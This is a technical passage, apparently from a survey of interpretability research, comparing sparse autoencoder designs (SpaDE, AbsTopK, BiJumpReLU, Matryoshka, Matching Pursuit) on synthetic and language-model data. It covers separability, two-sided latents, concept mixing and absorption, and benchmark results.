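To move closer to real networks, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on strings from an artificial English-like grammar. They trained autoencoders with 256 latents on its 128-dimensional activation vectors and treated parts of speech as the concepts. Different parts of speech had different intrinsic dimensions, and TopK needed a different $k$ for each to bring its error below 5%. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower scores, which peaked at a different L0 for each part of speech. The tuning favoured the other designs, because the team reported the best results from a sweep for those designs but took SpaDE's settings from the synthetic experiments.

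The image experiment used DINOv2 and ten classes of photograph, with about 1,500 images per class and 261 tokens per image. SpaDE had the highest-scoring latents for every class and reached an F1 of 1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. The scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied from class to class, as one would expect if some classes are easier to separate with a flat boundary. The comparison with ordinary practice is limited because each dictionary had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of this DINOv2 version's activation vectors.

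Zhang and colleagues used the same ten classes with DINOv3, a newer version of the model. In one set of ReLU autoencoders, the best single latent for tench had an F1 of 0.446, and five latents together reached 0.768. So single half-spaces also fail to fully separate classes of real activation vectors, and groups of latents can again recover part of what they miss.

### Overlapping concepts and the choice of test data

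The concepts in all four of Hindupur's experiments were mutually exclusive, since each point belonged to one cluster, each token to one part of speech, and each image to one class. But language models often represent several concepts at once, and the superposition hypothesis depends on their doing so. Suppose one concept adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and another adds (0, 1). Inputs fall at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the flat boundary $x_1 = 0.5$ separates inputs with the first concept from those without it, whether or not the second is present. Half-spaces naturally suit concepts that add in this way. TopK with $k = 1$ and a latent along each direction would drop one of the two concepts at (1, 1).

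Hindupur's team accepts that overlapping concepts may change which latents should occur together, but maintains that the argument about assumptions still holds. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) qualifies that argument by showing that an encoder's implicit assumption generally concerns both how concepts are distributed and how the network mixes them into activation vectors, and that these two parts cannot be separated. The constraint set alone therefore does not determine which data an encoder suits.

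Every design also has more trouble separating clusters that partly overlap. Zhang's team tested overlapping clusters and counted it as an error when a latent included empty space. For a cluster that overlapped three others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.28, and using five latents raised it to only 0.63. For a cluster that overlapped one other, the F1 was 0.71 with one latent and 0.93 with four.

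The choice of test data also favours SpaDE. Its designers picked two properties, built synthetic data that had them, and gave SpaDE an encoder that handles both. Round, well-separated clusters are close to ideal for an encoder based on distances. The properties have some basis in real models, since earlier work found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. How common such concepts are is a separate question, and tests on clusters provide little evidence about continuous concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines how latents tile those. Other researchers have begun to use SpaDE. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) includes it among eight designs trained on OthelloGPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, along with a new variant that scores prototypes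 by cosine similarity instead of distance.

SpaDE can also divide concepts too finely. In the six-cluster experiment, a clustering algorithm applied to its activations split one of the clusters in two. On the artificial grammar, SpaDE separated instances of a part of speech by their position in the sentence more sharply than the other designs, which could reflect real structure or needless subdivision. As $\lambda$ grows, the encoder represents each point with only its nearest prototypes, so a concept with many prototypes breaks into as many pieces. At the extreme, SpaDE becomes a list of typical examples, much like the infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent that Gao and colleagues warned about.

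## Opposite concepts: one two-sided latent or two one-sided ones

In every design compared so far, activations are zero or positive, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. A single latent therefore can't easily represent a concept with two opposite ends. *AbsTopK* gives the example of male and female, which may lie in opposite directions along one line in activation space. It allows negative activations so that one latent can represent both ends.

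### Where two one-sided latents meet

Let $t$ be a token's position on a gender axis, with "man" at 1, "woman" at −1 and unrelated tokens at 0. A non-negative latent pointing towards "man" can reconstruct only positive values of $t$, so negative values need a second latent pointing the other way. With ReLU and no biases, the boundary between the two latents is at $t = 0$. If JumpReLU thresholds were 0.5 for the "man" latent and 0.8 for the "woman" latent, neither would be active between −0.8 and 0.5. Under TopK, the sign of $t$ determines which of the two has a positive score, and that latent stays active only if its score is among the $k$ largest of all the latents.

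Non-negativity forces the split into two latents only in combination with sparsity. A single non-negative latent could cover the whole axis if the decoder bias moved to the "woman" end, with activations of 0 for "woman", 1 for unrelated tokens and 2 for "man". But it would be active on almost every token, which a sparse code is meant to avoid.

The same trade-off can produce two opposite latents for a variable that only goes up from zero. Suppose a variable is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the L1 penalty penalizes activations in proportion to their size. A single latent measuring up from 0 has an average activation of 1, while two latents measuring up and down from 1 have a combined average of 0.5, so the penalty favors the pair. If the variable is instead 0 on 60% of inputs and evenly spread on the rest, the average is 0.4 for the single latent and 0.8 for the pair, so the penalty favors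 the single latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves for the best autoencoder and finds the same rule, with one latent for a variable that is zero more than half the time and two opposite latents for a denser one.

Trained dictionaries fit this pattern. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of latents whose encoder and decoder directions are both nearly opposite. For each latent and its best-matching partner, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, so an exactly opposite pair scores 1. Most latents that were active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, in both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders. Rarer latents tended to score lower. Since few latents are active often (about 100 of 16,000 were active on over 10% of tokens at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B),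 near-exact splitting affects only a small part of a dictionary. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the pairs disappear when latents can have negative activations.

A non-negative autoencoder can also miss one of two opposite concepts. In a toy model with known concepts, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found pairs of concepts pointing in opposite directions for which the autoencoder had learned only one latent. In one case, the latent pointed almost exactly opposite to a concept (absolute cosine 0.9997) and was never active when that concept was present. Matching each concept separately to its nearest latent by absolute cosine would count both concepts as recovered. One-to-one matching, which the mean correlation coefficient uses, would assign the latent to only one of them.

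### Activation functions as proximal operators

To show that non-negativity is optional, *AbsTopK* derives the usual activation functions from sparse coding, the older problem of describing a vector with few entries from a fixed dictionary. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, the problem is to find the activations $f$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - b_{dec} - Df \rVert^2 + r(f)$$

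where $r$ is a penalty that favours sparse lists. A standard method alternates between a gradient step on the reconstruction error and a correction for the penalty. The correction is called a proximal operator:

$$\mathrm{prox}_r(z) = \arg\min_{v}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - z \rVert^2 + r(v)$$

In plain words, it takes a list of scores $z$ and returns the best compromise between staying close to $z$ and keeping the penalty low. Starting from $f = 0$ with a step size of 1, the first gradient step gives $D^\top(x - b_{dec})$, so the first estimate is

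$$f = \mathrm{prox}_r\big(D^\top (x - b_{dec})\big)$$

If we replace $D^\top$ with learned weights $W_{enc}$ and $-D^\top b_{dec}$ with a learned bias $b_{enc}$, this becomes the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, with the proximal operator as its activation function.

Each common activation function corresponds to one penalty. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, the slope of $\tfrac{1}{2}(v - z)^2 + \lambda v$ is $v - z + \lambda$, which is zero at $v = z - \lambda$. If that value is negative, the best permitted choice is 0. The result is a ReLU shifted by $\lambda$, and the subtraction is the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. A penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent gives JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, by the earlier comparison for clusters. For TopK, the penalty is zero when at most $k$ latents are active and infinite otherwise, which gives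 the projection also described there.

All three penalties also place an infinite cost on negative entries, and sparsity doesn't require that. Without it, the same derivation gives two-sided versions:

| Sparsity penalty | Non-negative version | Two-sided version |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ times total size | $z - \lambda$ if $z > \lambda$ | $z$ moved towards 0 by $\lambda$ if $\lvert z \rvert > \lambda$ |
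| $\lambda$ per active latent | $z$ if $z > \sqrt{2\lambda}$ | $z$ if $\lvert z \rvert > \sqrt{2\lambda}$ |
| At most $k$ active | $z$ if positive and among the $k$ largest | $z$ if $\lvert z \rvert$ is among the $k$ largest |

The two-sided version in the bottom row is AbsTopK. The derivation shows that it is as natural as TopK, but experiments are needed to determine whether language models contain many two-sided concepts.

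### One axis under both rules

Suppose activation vectors have two coordinates, with gender along the first and an unrelated concept along the second. The TopK dictionary has latents at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), while the AbsTopK dictionary has only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both use $k = 1$ and no biases.

| Input | TopK scores | TopK keeps | AbsTopK scores | AbsTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 2, −2, 0.5 | latent 1 at 2 | 2, 0.5 | latent 1 at 2 |
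| (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | latent 2 at 1.5 | −1.5, 0.5 | latent 1 at −1.5 |

TopK and AbsTopK give identical reconstructions with one active latent per input, so their L0 is the same. AbsTopK needs one fewer latent in its dictionary. If TopK had only latents 1 and 3, it would reconstruct the second input as (0, 0.5) and lose the gender information.

In general, an AbsTopK autoencoder with $M$ latents computes the same function as a TopK autoencoder with $2M$ latents arranged in exactly opposite pairs, because one score in each pair is the absolute value of the two-sided score. At equal width, AbsTopK therefore has twice as many one-sided directions to choose from, for about the same number of parameters. Comparing the two at equal width tests whether opposite pairs are a good use of parameters, but a test of whether two-sided latents are better in themselves should give the non-negative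 autoencoder twice the width.

### Experiments with AbsTopK

*AbsTopK* compared TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK autoencoders of equal width, with 16 latents per dimension of the activation vector, on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. It set $k$ to about a tenth of the number of dimensions, from 51 for Pythia to 256 for Qwen. The AbsTopK autoencoders had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. The JumpReLU curves are a weak baseline because the paper varied their sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand.

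They then ran six tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders, at two layers of each model. The tests cover absorption, sparse probing, unlearning dangerous biology, separating the attributes of an entity, removing spurious correlations, and disrupting one classifier without affecting others. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. It won every comparison on the last two tests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.35 on removing spurious correlations, against 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK. One of the datasets for that test links gender with profession, so an advantage for two-sided latents is plausible. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) omits the last two tests because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability. The benchmark table also doesn't report variation between seeds,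 and many of the gaps on the other tests are only 0.01 to 0.03.

The team also used latents to steer models towards safer answers. They compared this with difference-in-means, which finds a direction by taking the average activation vector over examples labelled as having a concept and subtracting the average over examples without it. On Qwen3-4B at layer 18, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3. Difference-in-means reached 80.6, JumpReLU 79.1 and TopK 78.2. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. In the other three settings, difference-in-means beat AbsTopK on HarmBench by up to one point, while AbsTopK did as well or slightly better on MMLU.

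The direct evidence for two-sided meaning is a single latent. On pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman", its activation was positive for one word and negative for the other. The paper does not report how many latents behave like this.

### Two-sided thresholds

Wieciech and colleagues compared a two-sided gated autoencoder with ordinary gated autoencoders of the same width and twice the width. The two-sided latents are positive above an upper threshold, negative below a lower one, and zero in between. On synthetic data made of signed axes, an ordinary autoencoder with 128 latents estimated the size of negative values badly, but one with 256 latents did well. The two-sided autoencoder matched the wider one's reconstruction error to within 0.1% with only 128 latents. Doubling the width of the non-negative design thus removed its disadvantage, as expected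 from the pairing argument.

One experiment compared 16,384 two-sided latents with 32,768 ordinary gated ones at three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the two-sided latents explained between 0.8 percentage points less variance and 2.2 points more. Their clearest advantage was that the share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. When both designs had 16,384 latents, the two-sided one explained over a point more variance at the MLP outputs, almost the same amount in the residual stream (the running state passed between layers), and slightly less at the attention outputs.

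Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, removed the non-negativity constraint from JumpReLU. Their BiJumpReLU function has two learned thresholds per latent:

$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i < \tau_i^- \text{ or } z_i > \tau_i^+, \qquad f_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

If negative activations count as active, a latent's receptive field is everything outside the slab between two parallel hyperplanes. No single ReLU or JumpReLU latent can have that shape. Hu's team argues that a direction and its reverse are geometrically equivalent, so there is no reason for an encoder to favor one.

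They also prove that suitable thresholds exist when interference between directions is low. Suppose at most $K$ concepts are present, each with strength 1 or −1, and no two directions overlap by more than $\epsilon$, as measured by a version of the dot product adjusted to the dictionary. An absent concept then scores at most $K\epsilon$ in absolute value, and a present one at least $1 - (K-1)\epsilon$. A threshold can separate the two if $\epsilon < 1/(2K - 1)$, which is about 0.026 for $K = 20$ and 0.010 for $K = 50$.

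The same limit defines their measure of stability, which concerns how distinguishable the latents within one dictionary are and has nothing to do with agreement between seeds. For TopK, it is the share of latent pairs whose overlap is below $1/(2k - 1)$. The results for Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, averaged over six layers, were:

| Design | Explained variance (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
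| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| AbsTopK, $k = 50$ | 88.1 | 39.1 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which included two image generators. Negative activations can explain only part of this advantage. JumpReLU comes close to BiJumpReLU in the table without negative activations, while AbsTopK, which allows them, had higher explained variance than TopK in only four of the eight combinations. Stability also depends heavily on L0, as the two TopK rows show, and Hu and colleagues did not match L0 across designs. Their language-model dictionaries had about 220,000 latents but only 300,000 training vectors per layer, so good reconstruction may partly reflect memorisation.

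### When the two ends are unrelated

Many concepts have no opposite. A latent for Hebrew script has no obvious use for negative activations, so training might use them for an unrelated concept. Wieciech and colleagues calculated how much this would hurt reconstruction. If two equally common concepts never occur together and their directions have a cosine of $c \le 0$, representing both with one signed latent loses a fraction $(1 + c)/2$ of their squared length. The loss is half for perpendicular directions, 10% for a cosine of −0.8, and nothing for exact opposites. Reconstruction error therefore discourages arbitrary pairings, but it is just as low for unrelated concepts that happen to point in opposite directions as it is for antonyms that do.

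Separate concepts would rarely point in nearly opposite directions if their directions were random, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But a network trained to save space may place them close to opposite. In the toy model of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, separate concepts lay in opposite directions along the same line, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

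In real language models, the available evidence supports the objection. Wieciech and colleagues found that between 4% and 77% of latents regularly used both signs, depending on the site and the width. But in a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between a latent's two sides. The same was true of every design tested, including nearly opposite pairs of latents in ordinary gated autoencoders. One two-sided latent had the phrase "Parent Revolution" on one side and words about Murdoch-owned media on the other. The team concluded that using both signs mostly saves capacity and seldom captures a nameable axis.

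The opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues studied support the same conclusion. One pair from Gemma 2 2B separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along the pair pushed the model towards whichever topic each latent had tracked in that text. A judge model found 4% of the outputs unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, but 71% when it compared them with examples from other texts. The two latents in a pair may therefore mark whichever topics are competing in the current context, rather than having fixed, opposite meanings.

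A signed latent can still be useful for control. In interventions by Wieciech and colleagues, changing the sign of one such latent moved the model's behaviour in both directions, but a pair of opposite non-negative latents did not. Signed latents reduce labelling work by less than they reduce the number of latents, because someone has to read the positive and negative examples separately before deciding whether they belong to one concept.

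## Correlated and nested concepts in synthetic data: when latents mix or absorb them

The clusters in the separability experiment were mutually exclusive, as are the two ends of a signed axis. Many other concepts tend to occur together, and some occur only with a more general one, as "lion" occurs only with "starts with L". These patterns let an autoencoder keep fewer latents active, but this can damage the dictionary in two ways. In mixing, one latent's direction blends several correlated concepts. In absorption, a specific latent partly replaces a general one, which then stays inactive on some inputs where it should be active. Synthetic data are useful for studying both because the experimenter knows every concept's direction and when it is present.

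### Why one latent blends two concepts

Suppose concept A appears with size 1, and in a share $p$ of those cases a perpendicular concept B of the same size appears too. Only one latent may be active. A latent that points along A reconstructs A perfectly when it is alone and misses all of B when both are present, so its expected squared error is $p$. A latent halfway between the two directions reconstructs A and B together perfectly, because their sum lies along it. When A is alone, this latent captures half the squared length, which gives an expected error of $(1-p)/2$. The mixed latent wins when

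$$\frac{1-p}{2} < p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Intermediate angles do better still. For a latent tilted from A towards B by an angle $\theta$, the expected error is

$$E(\theta) = (1-p)\sin^2\theta + p\,(1 - \sin 2\theta), \qquad \text{smallest at } \tan 2\theta = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 1/3$ the best tilt is 22.5 degrees, which gives an error of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the pure latent. At $p = 0.1$ the best tilt is still about 6 degrees. Some tilt therefore reduces the error whenever the concepts co-occur, and one third is just the point at which an even blend starts to beat a pure latent.

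Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general result for TopK autoencoders without biases whose encoder and decoder share weights. If some inputs contain more than $k$ perpendicular concepts, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there.

### Too low and too high an L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of concepts present) was 2. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, the latents for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept but nothing from one another's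 concepts. When the correlation was negative, these latents picked up a negative amount of the first concept, and when there was no correlation, each still represented only its own concept.

Those last two results do not follow from the proof alone, since without biases any co-occurrence pulls a latent towards the missing concept. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average amount of a concept that the autoencoder often drops. A latent then only has to correct for departures from that average, which are negative for concepts that appear together less often than chance. Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, because most pairs of concepts in language are largely unrelated. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

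A larger experiment used 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a blend of concepts, and the latents for frequent concepts were affected most. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also learned blends, but many latents were correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88.

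Setting L0 too low was also harder to undo than setting it too high. When the team lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder finished with the correct concepts. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many blends remained. This fits the calculation above, because blending reduces reconstruction error when L0 is below its true value but has no comparable benefit when L0 is above it.

JumpReLU autoencoders depended on L0 in broadly the same way, but they were less likely to end up at a wrong value. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of the penalty weight $\lambda$. They followed an Anthropic recipe whose loss differs from the original JumpReLU loss. The penalty rises with an activation's size and then levels off, and the gradient reaches the other weights through the threshold. The stability may therefore come as much from the recipe as from the activation function.

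### Estimating the right L0 in a language model

In a language model nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the decoder alone, using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of its $M$ directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|d_i \cdot d_j|}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}$$

If two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same extra concept, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of 0, so mixing raises the average cosine between latents. In the toy data, this average was lowest at the true L0. When a dictionary had only 25 latents for the 50 concepts, the minimum moved to an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent concepts an input contained on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained traces of concepts that had no latent of their own. So the right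 L0 depends on the width of the dictionary, and a narrow dictionary mixes concepts at any L0.

The team then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks peaked near the same L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the measure was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so by this standard they mix concepts. The measure is better for ruling out low L0 values than for choosing an exact one, since it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 at layer 5 of Gemma.

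A single L0 may not suit every latent. When the team projected the activation vectors onto the decoder directions of a BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, as expected with less mixing, but a large new group of strong projections also appeared. The team suspects that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. Tests on single concepts support the idea that the best L0 varies. In *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), latents for the first letter of a word were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. For a rare letter such as Z, the lowest L0 was best.

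### How "lion" goes missing from the L-words

In the opening example, B never appeared without A. With a second latent, that autoencoder can reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, by pointing one latent along A and the other along A plus B. This is called absorption, because the latent for A does not activate when B is present, even though A is present too.

Let the unit vector $g$ be the direction for "starts with L", and let $s$ be a perpendicular unit vector for whatever is specific to "lion". The activation vector is $g$ on "lamp" and $g + s$ on "lion". The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are active on "lion". In the absorbed version, the general latent's encoder changes from $g$ to $g - s$, and the specific latent's decoder changes from $s$ to $s + g$.

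| Token | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | general at 1 | general at 1 |
| "lion" | general at 1, specific at 1 | specific at 1 |

On "lion", the general latent now scores $(g - s)\cdot(g + s) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and the specific latent adds $s + g$, so the reconstruction is still exact. The flat boundary of the general latent's half-space has tilted so that "lion" lies outside. Because each word's specific direction gives the boundary another dimension to tilt in, one flat boundary can leave out many words. Someone reading the latent's strongest examples would see only words beginning with L and have no reason to suspect that other L words were missing.

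The L1 penalty falls with each step towards this arrangement. Chanin and colleagues describe partial absorption with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, where the general latent has encoder $g - \delta s$ and the specific latent has decoder $s + \delta g$. On "lion", the general latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent's is 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Their proof allows the specific latent's decoder direction to grow longer as $\delta$ rises. If its length is fixed at 1, the specific latent's activation has to be $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so absorption still reduces the sum, but only from 2 to 1.41.

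With a penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, partial absorption doesn't reduce the penalty until the general latent switches off on "lion". Switching it off adds $(1-\delta)^2$ to the error and reduces the penalty by $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss once the specific latent carries enough of $g$ that $(1-\delta)^2 < \lambda$. The specific latent can then take over the rest of $g$.

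TopK has no sparsity penalty, but it still favors absorption because it fixes the number of active latents. Suppose $k = 2$ and "lion" appears inside a quotation, which the network represents as a third concept. If $g$ and $s$ have separate latents, the autoencoder has to drop one of the three concepts. With absorption, one latent covers both $g$ and $s$, which leaves the other for the quotation. Under BatchTopK, the freed activation can go to another token in the batch. If $k$ were large enough to cover every concept, both dictionaries would reconstruct perfectly and absorption would not reduce the error, but in a language model $k$ is nearly always too small.

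### Absorption in toy data and in one real latent

Chanin and colleagues first trained a ReLU autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered all four. When the second concept could occur only with the first, the first concept's latent did not activate if both were present, as in the example. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated concepts correctly.

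Absorption was only partial when the data were less regular. When the general concept varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 alongside the specific one, and did not fire if the general concept was somewhat weaker than usual. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell only to 0.67.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ and 12 concepts also showed clear absorption. The stated probabilities imply that inputs contained 2.14 concepts on average, slightly more than the average of 2 active latents that BatchTopK allows. Absorbing the nested concept lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within that limit. This supports the account of TopK above, but the experiment doesn't show whether BatchTopK would absorb anything if it could activate more latents than it needed.

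In a JumpReLU autoencoder from Gemma Scope, at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent identified words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for S (a simple classifier trained with labels), about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After the team removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect, so the model was using the S component that the latent had absorbed.

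### Measured absorption and splitting by design

Absorption differs from splitting, in which a general concept divides into narrower ones that a person can still name. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder at layer 0, one latent responded to words beginning with lowercase "l" and another to those beginning with capital "L". To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and count each added latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01 each. Splitting was more common at lower L0 (fewer active latents).

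"A is for Absorption" counts absorption only when all the latents that a letter's feature is split across are inactive, a probe trained on labels recognises the letter, and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. This misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together, so it probably underestimates the true rate. Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including hundreds of JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, ReLU autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate rose with width and fell as L0 increased. The other autoencoders differed in L0 and base model, so their rates can't be used to rank the architectures.

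A fairer comparison comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, who trained seven designs on the same data in the same order. Their absorption score also counts partial cases. If $r$ is the direction of the labelled probe, the score for a token is the share of the autoencoder's contribution along $r$ that comes from latents outside the main group:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} f_i\, d_i \cdot r}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} f_i\, d_i \cdot r + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot r}$$

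For "lion" in the worked example, this equals $\delta$. With their settings, any other active latent that aligns even slightly with the letter's direction counts towards the score, so some of the score may come from incidental overlap.

These results are for Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, with 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to about 1,000. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested parts of the dictionary, absorbed least, and ReLU absorbed most. P-annealing, which gradually turns the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents, consistently absorbed less than the gated design but reconstructed worse. Karvonen and colleagues reported that the Matryoshka design did 30 to 40% better on absorption and on removing spurious correlations. Every design absorbed less at higher L0 and more with wider dictionaries, though width made only a slight difference with Matryoshka training.

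The Matryoshka autoencoders in this comparison use the BatchTopK activation function, so their advantage over ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders comes from the loss. This advantage was clearest at an L0 of 40 to 200 and often disappeared above that. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka autoencoders showed no advantage in removing spurious correlations, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts weakly.

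### How Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders work

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and adds up the reconstruction errors of several opening stretches of the list. With stretches of length $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

plus the auxiliary term for dead latents, where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Early latents have to be useful on their own, so training tends to place common, general concepts there.

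This penalizes absorption. Suppose the first stretch contains the latent for "starts with L" and a later one adds the latent for "lion". With separate latents, the first stretch reconstructs $g$ on "lion" but misses $s$, for an error of 1. With absorption, the "starts with L" latent does not fire on "lion", so the first stretch misses both, for an error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs "lion" perfectly either way, so only the error in the first stretch favours separate latents.

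The nested loss may have a drawback, because each opening stretch of latents is a narrow autoencoder, and narrow autoencoders mix concepts. According to the formula from the opening example, if "lion" made up 1% of L-words, the latent in a one-latent first stretch would tilt toward "lion" by less than a degree. A specific concept present in a third of the general concept's cases would tilt it by 22.5 degrees. Matryoshka training should therefore work best when specific concepts are much rarer than general ones.

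Matching Pursuit changes how the autoencoder selects latents. It has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains, $k$ times in all:

$$i_t = \arg\max_i\, d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{i_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{i_t}, \qquad r_0 = x$$

Suppose two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input is (2, 1), and $k = 2$. If a TopK encoder used the decoder directions as its weights, the activations would be 2 and 2.2, and the reconstruction, (3.76, 1.32), would count the shared part twice. Matching Pursuit picks the second latent at 2.2, which leaves (0.24, −0.32), and then the first at 0.24. Its reconstruction is (2, 1.32), with a squared error of 0.10. A trained TopK encoder can learn weights that avoid much of the double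 counting, but it computes all its scores at once and cannot adjust them for what the first latent has already explained.

### SynthSAEBench: 16,384 known concepts

Toy experiments with a few concepts may not predict how designs behave at a realistic size. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Each concept is a direction, and its cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. The most frequent concepts appear in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%. The average input contains 34 concepts. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the concepts in 128 trees, where a child can occur only with its parent and siblings cannot occur together. The data also include random correlations between concepts.

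The autoencoders had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of concepts in the synthetic data, because real dictionaries presumably also have fewer latents than a language model has concepts. The team trained five designs on 200 million samples each, at L0 from 15 to 45, with five seeds per setting. For the L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders, a controller adjusted $\lambda$ during training until they reached the chosen L0, which removes the L0 mismatch that weakened earlier comparisons.

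The recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient between latents and true directions, so a dictionary of 4,096 correct directions would score 1 even if it left out three quarters of the concepts. The F1 score for each latent uses its nearest concept as the target. In the table comparing the designs, the rankings of L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK come from a variant of the data with deeper trees, which gave the same general pattern as the standard data.

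| Design | Recovery | F1 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | highest | highest, peaking near 0.88 | low |
| JumpReLU | middle | middle | middle |
| BatchTopK | middle | middle | middle |
| Matching Pursuit | low | low | highest |
| L1 | low | low | low |

For most designs, the scores hardly varied between seeds. The designs also ranked the same when the strength of the correlations or the frequency of the concepts changed. One exception was data in which a concept's strength varied greatly between inputs. On that data, F1 fell for every design, and the L1 design had the best recovery, which the team could not explain.

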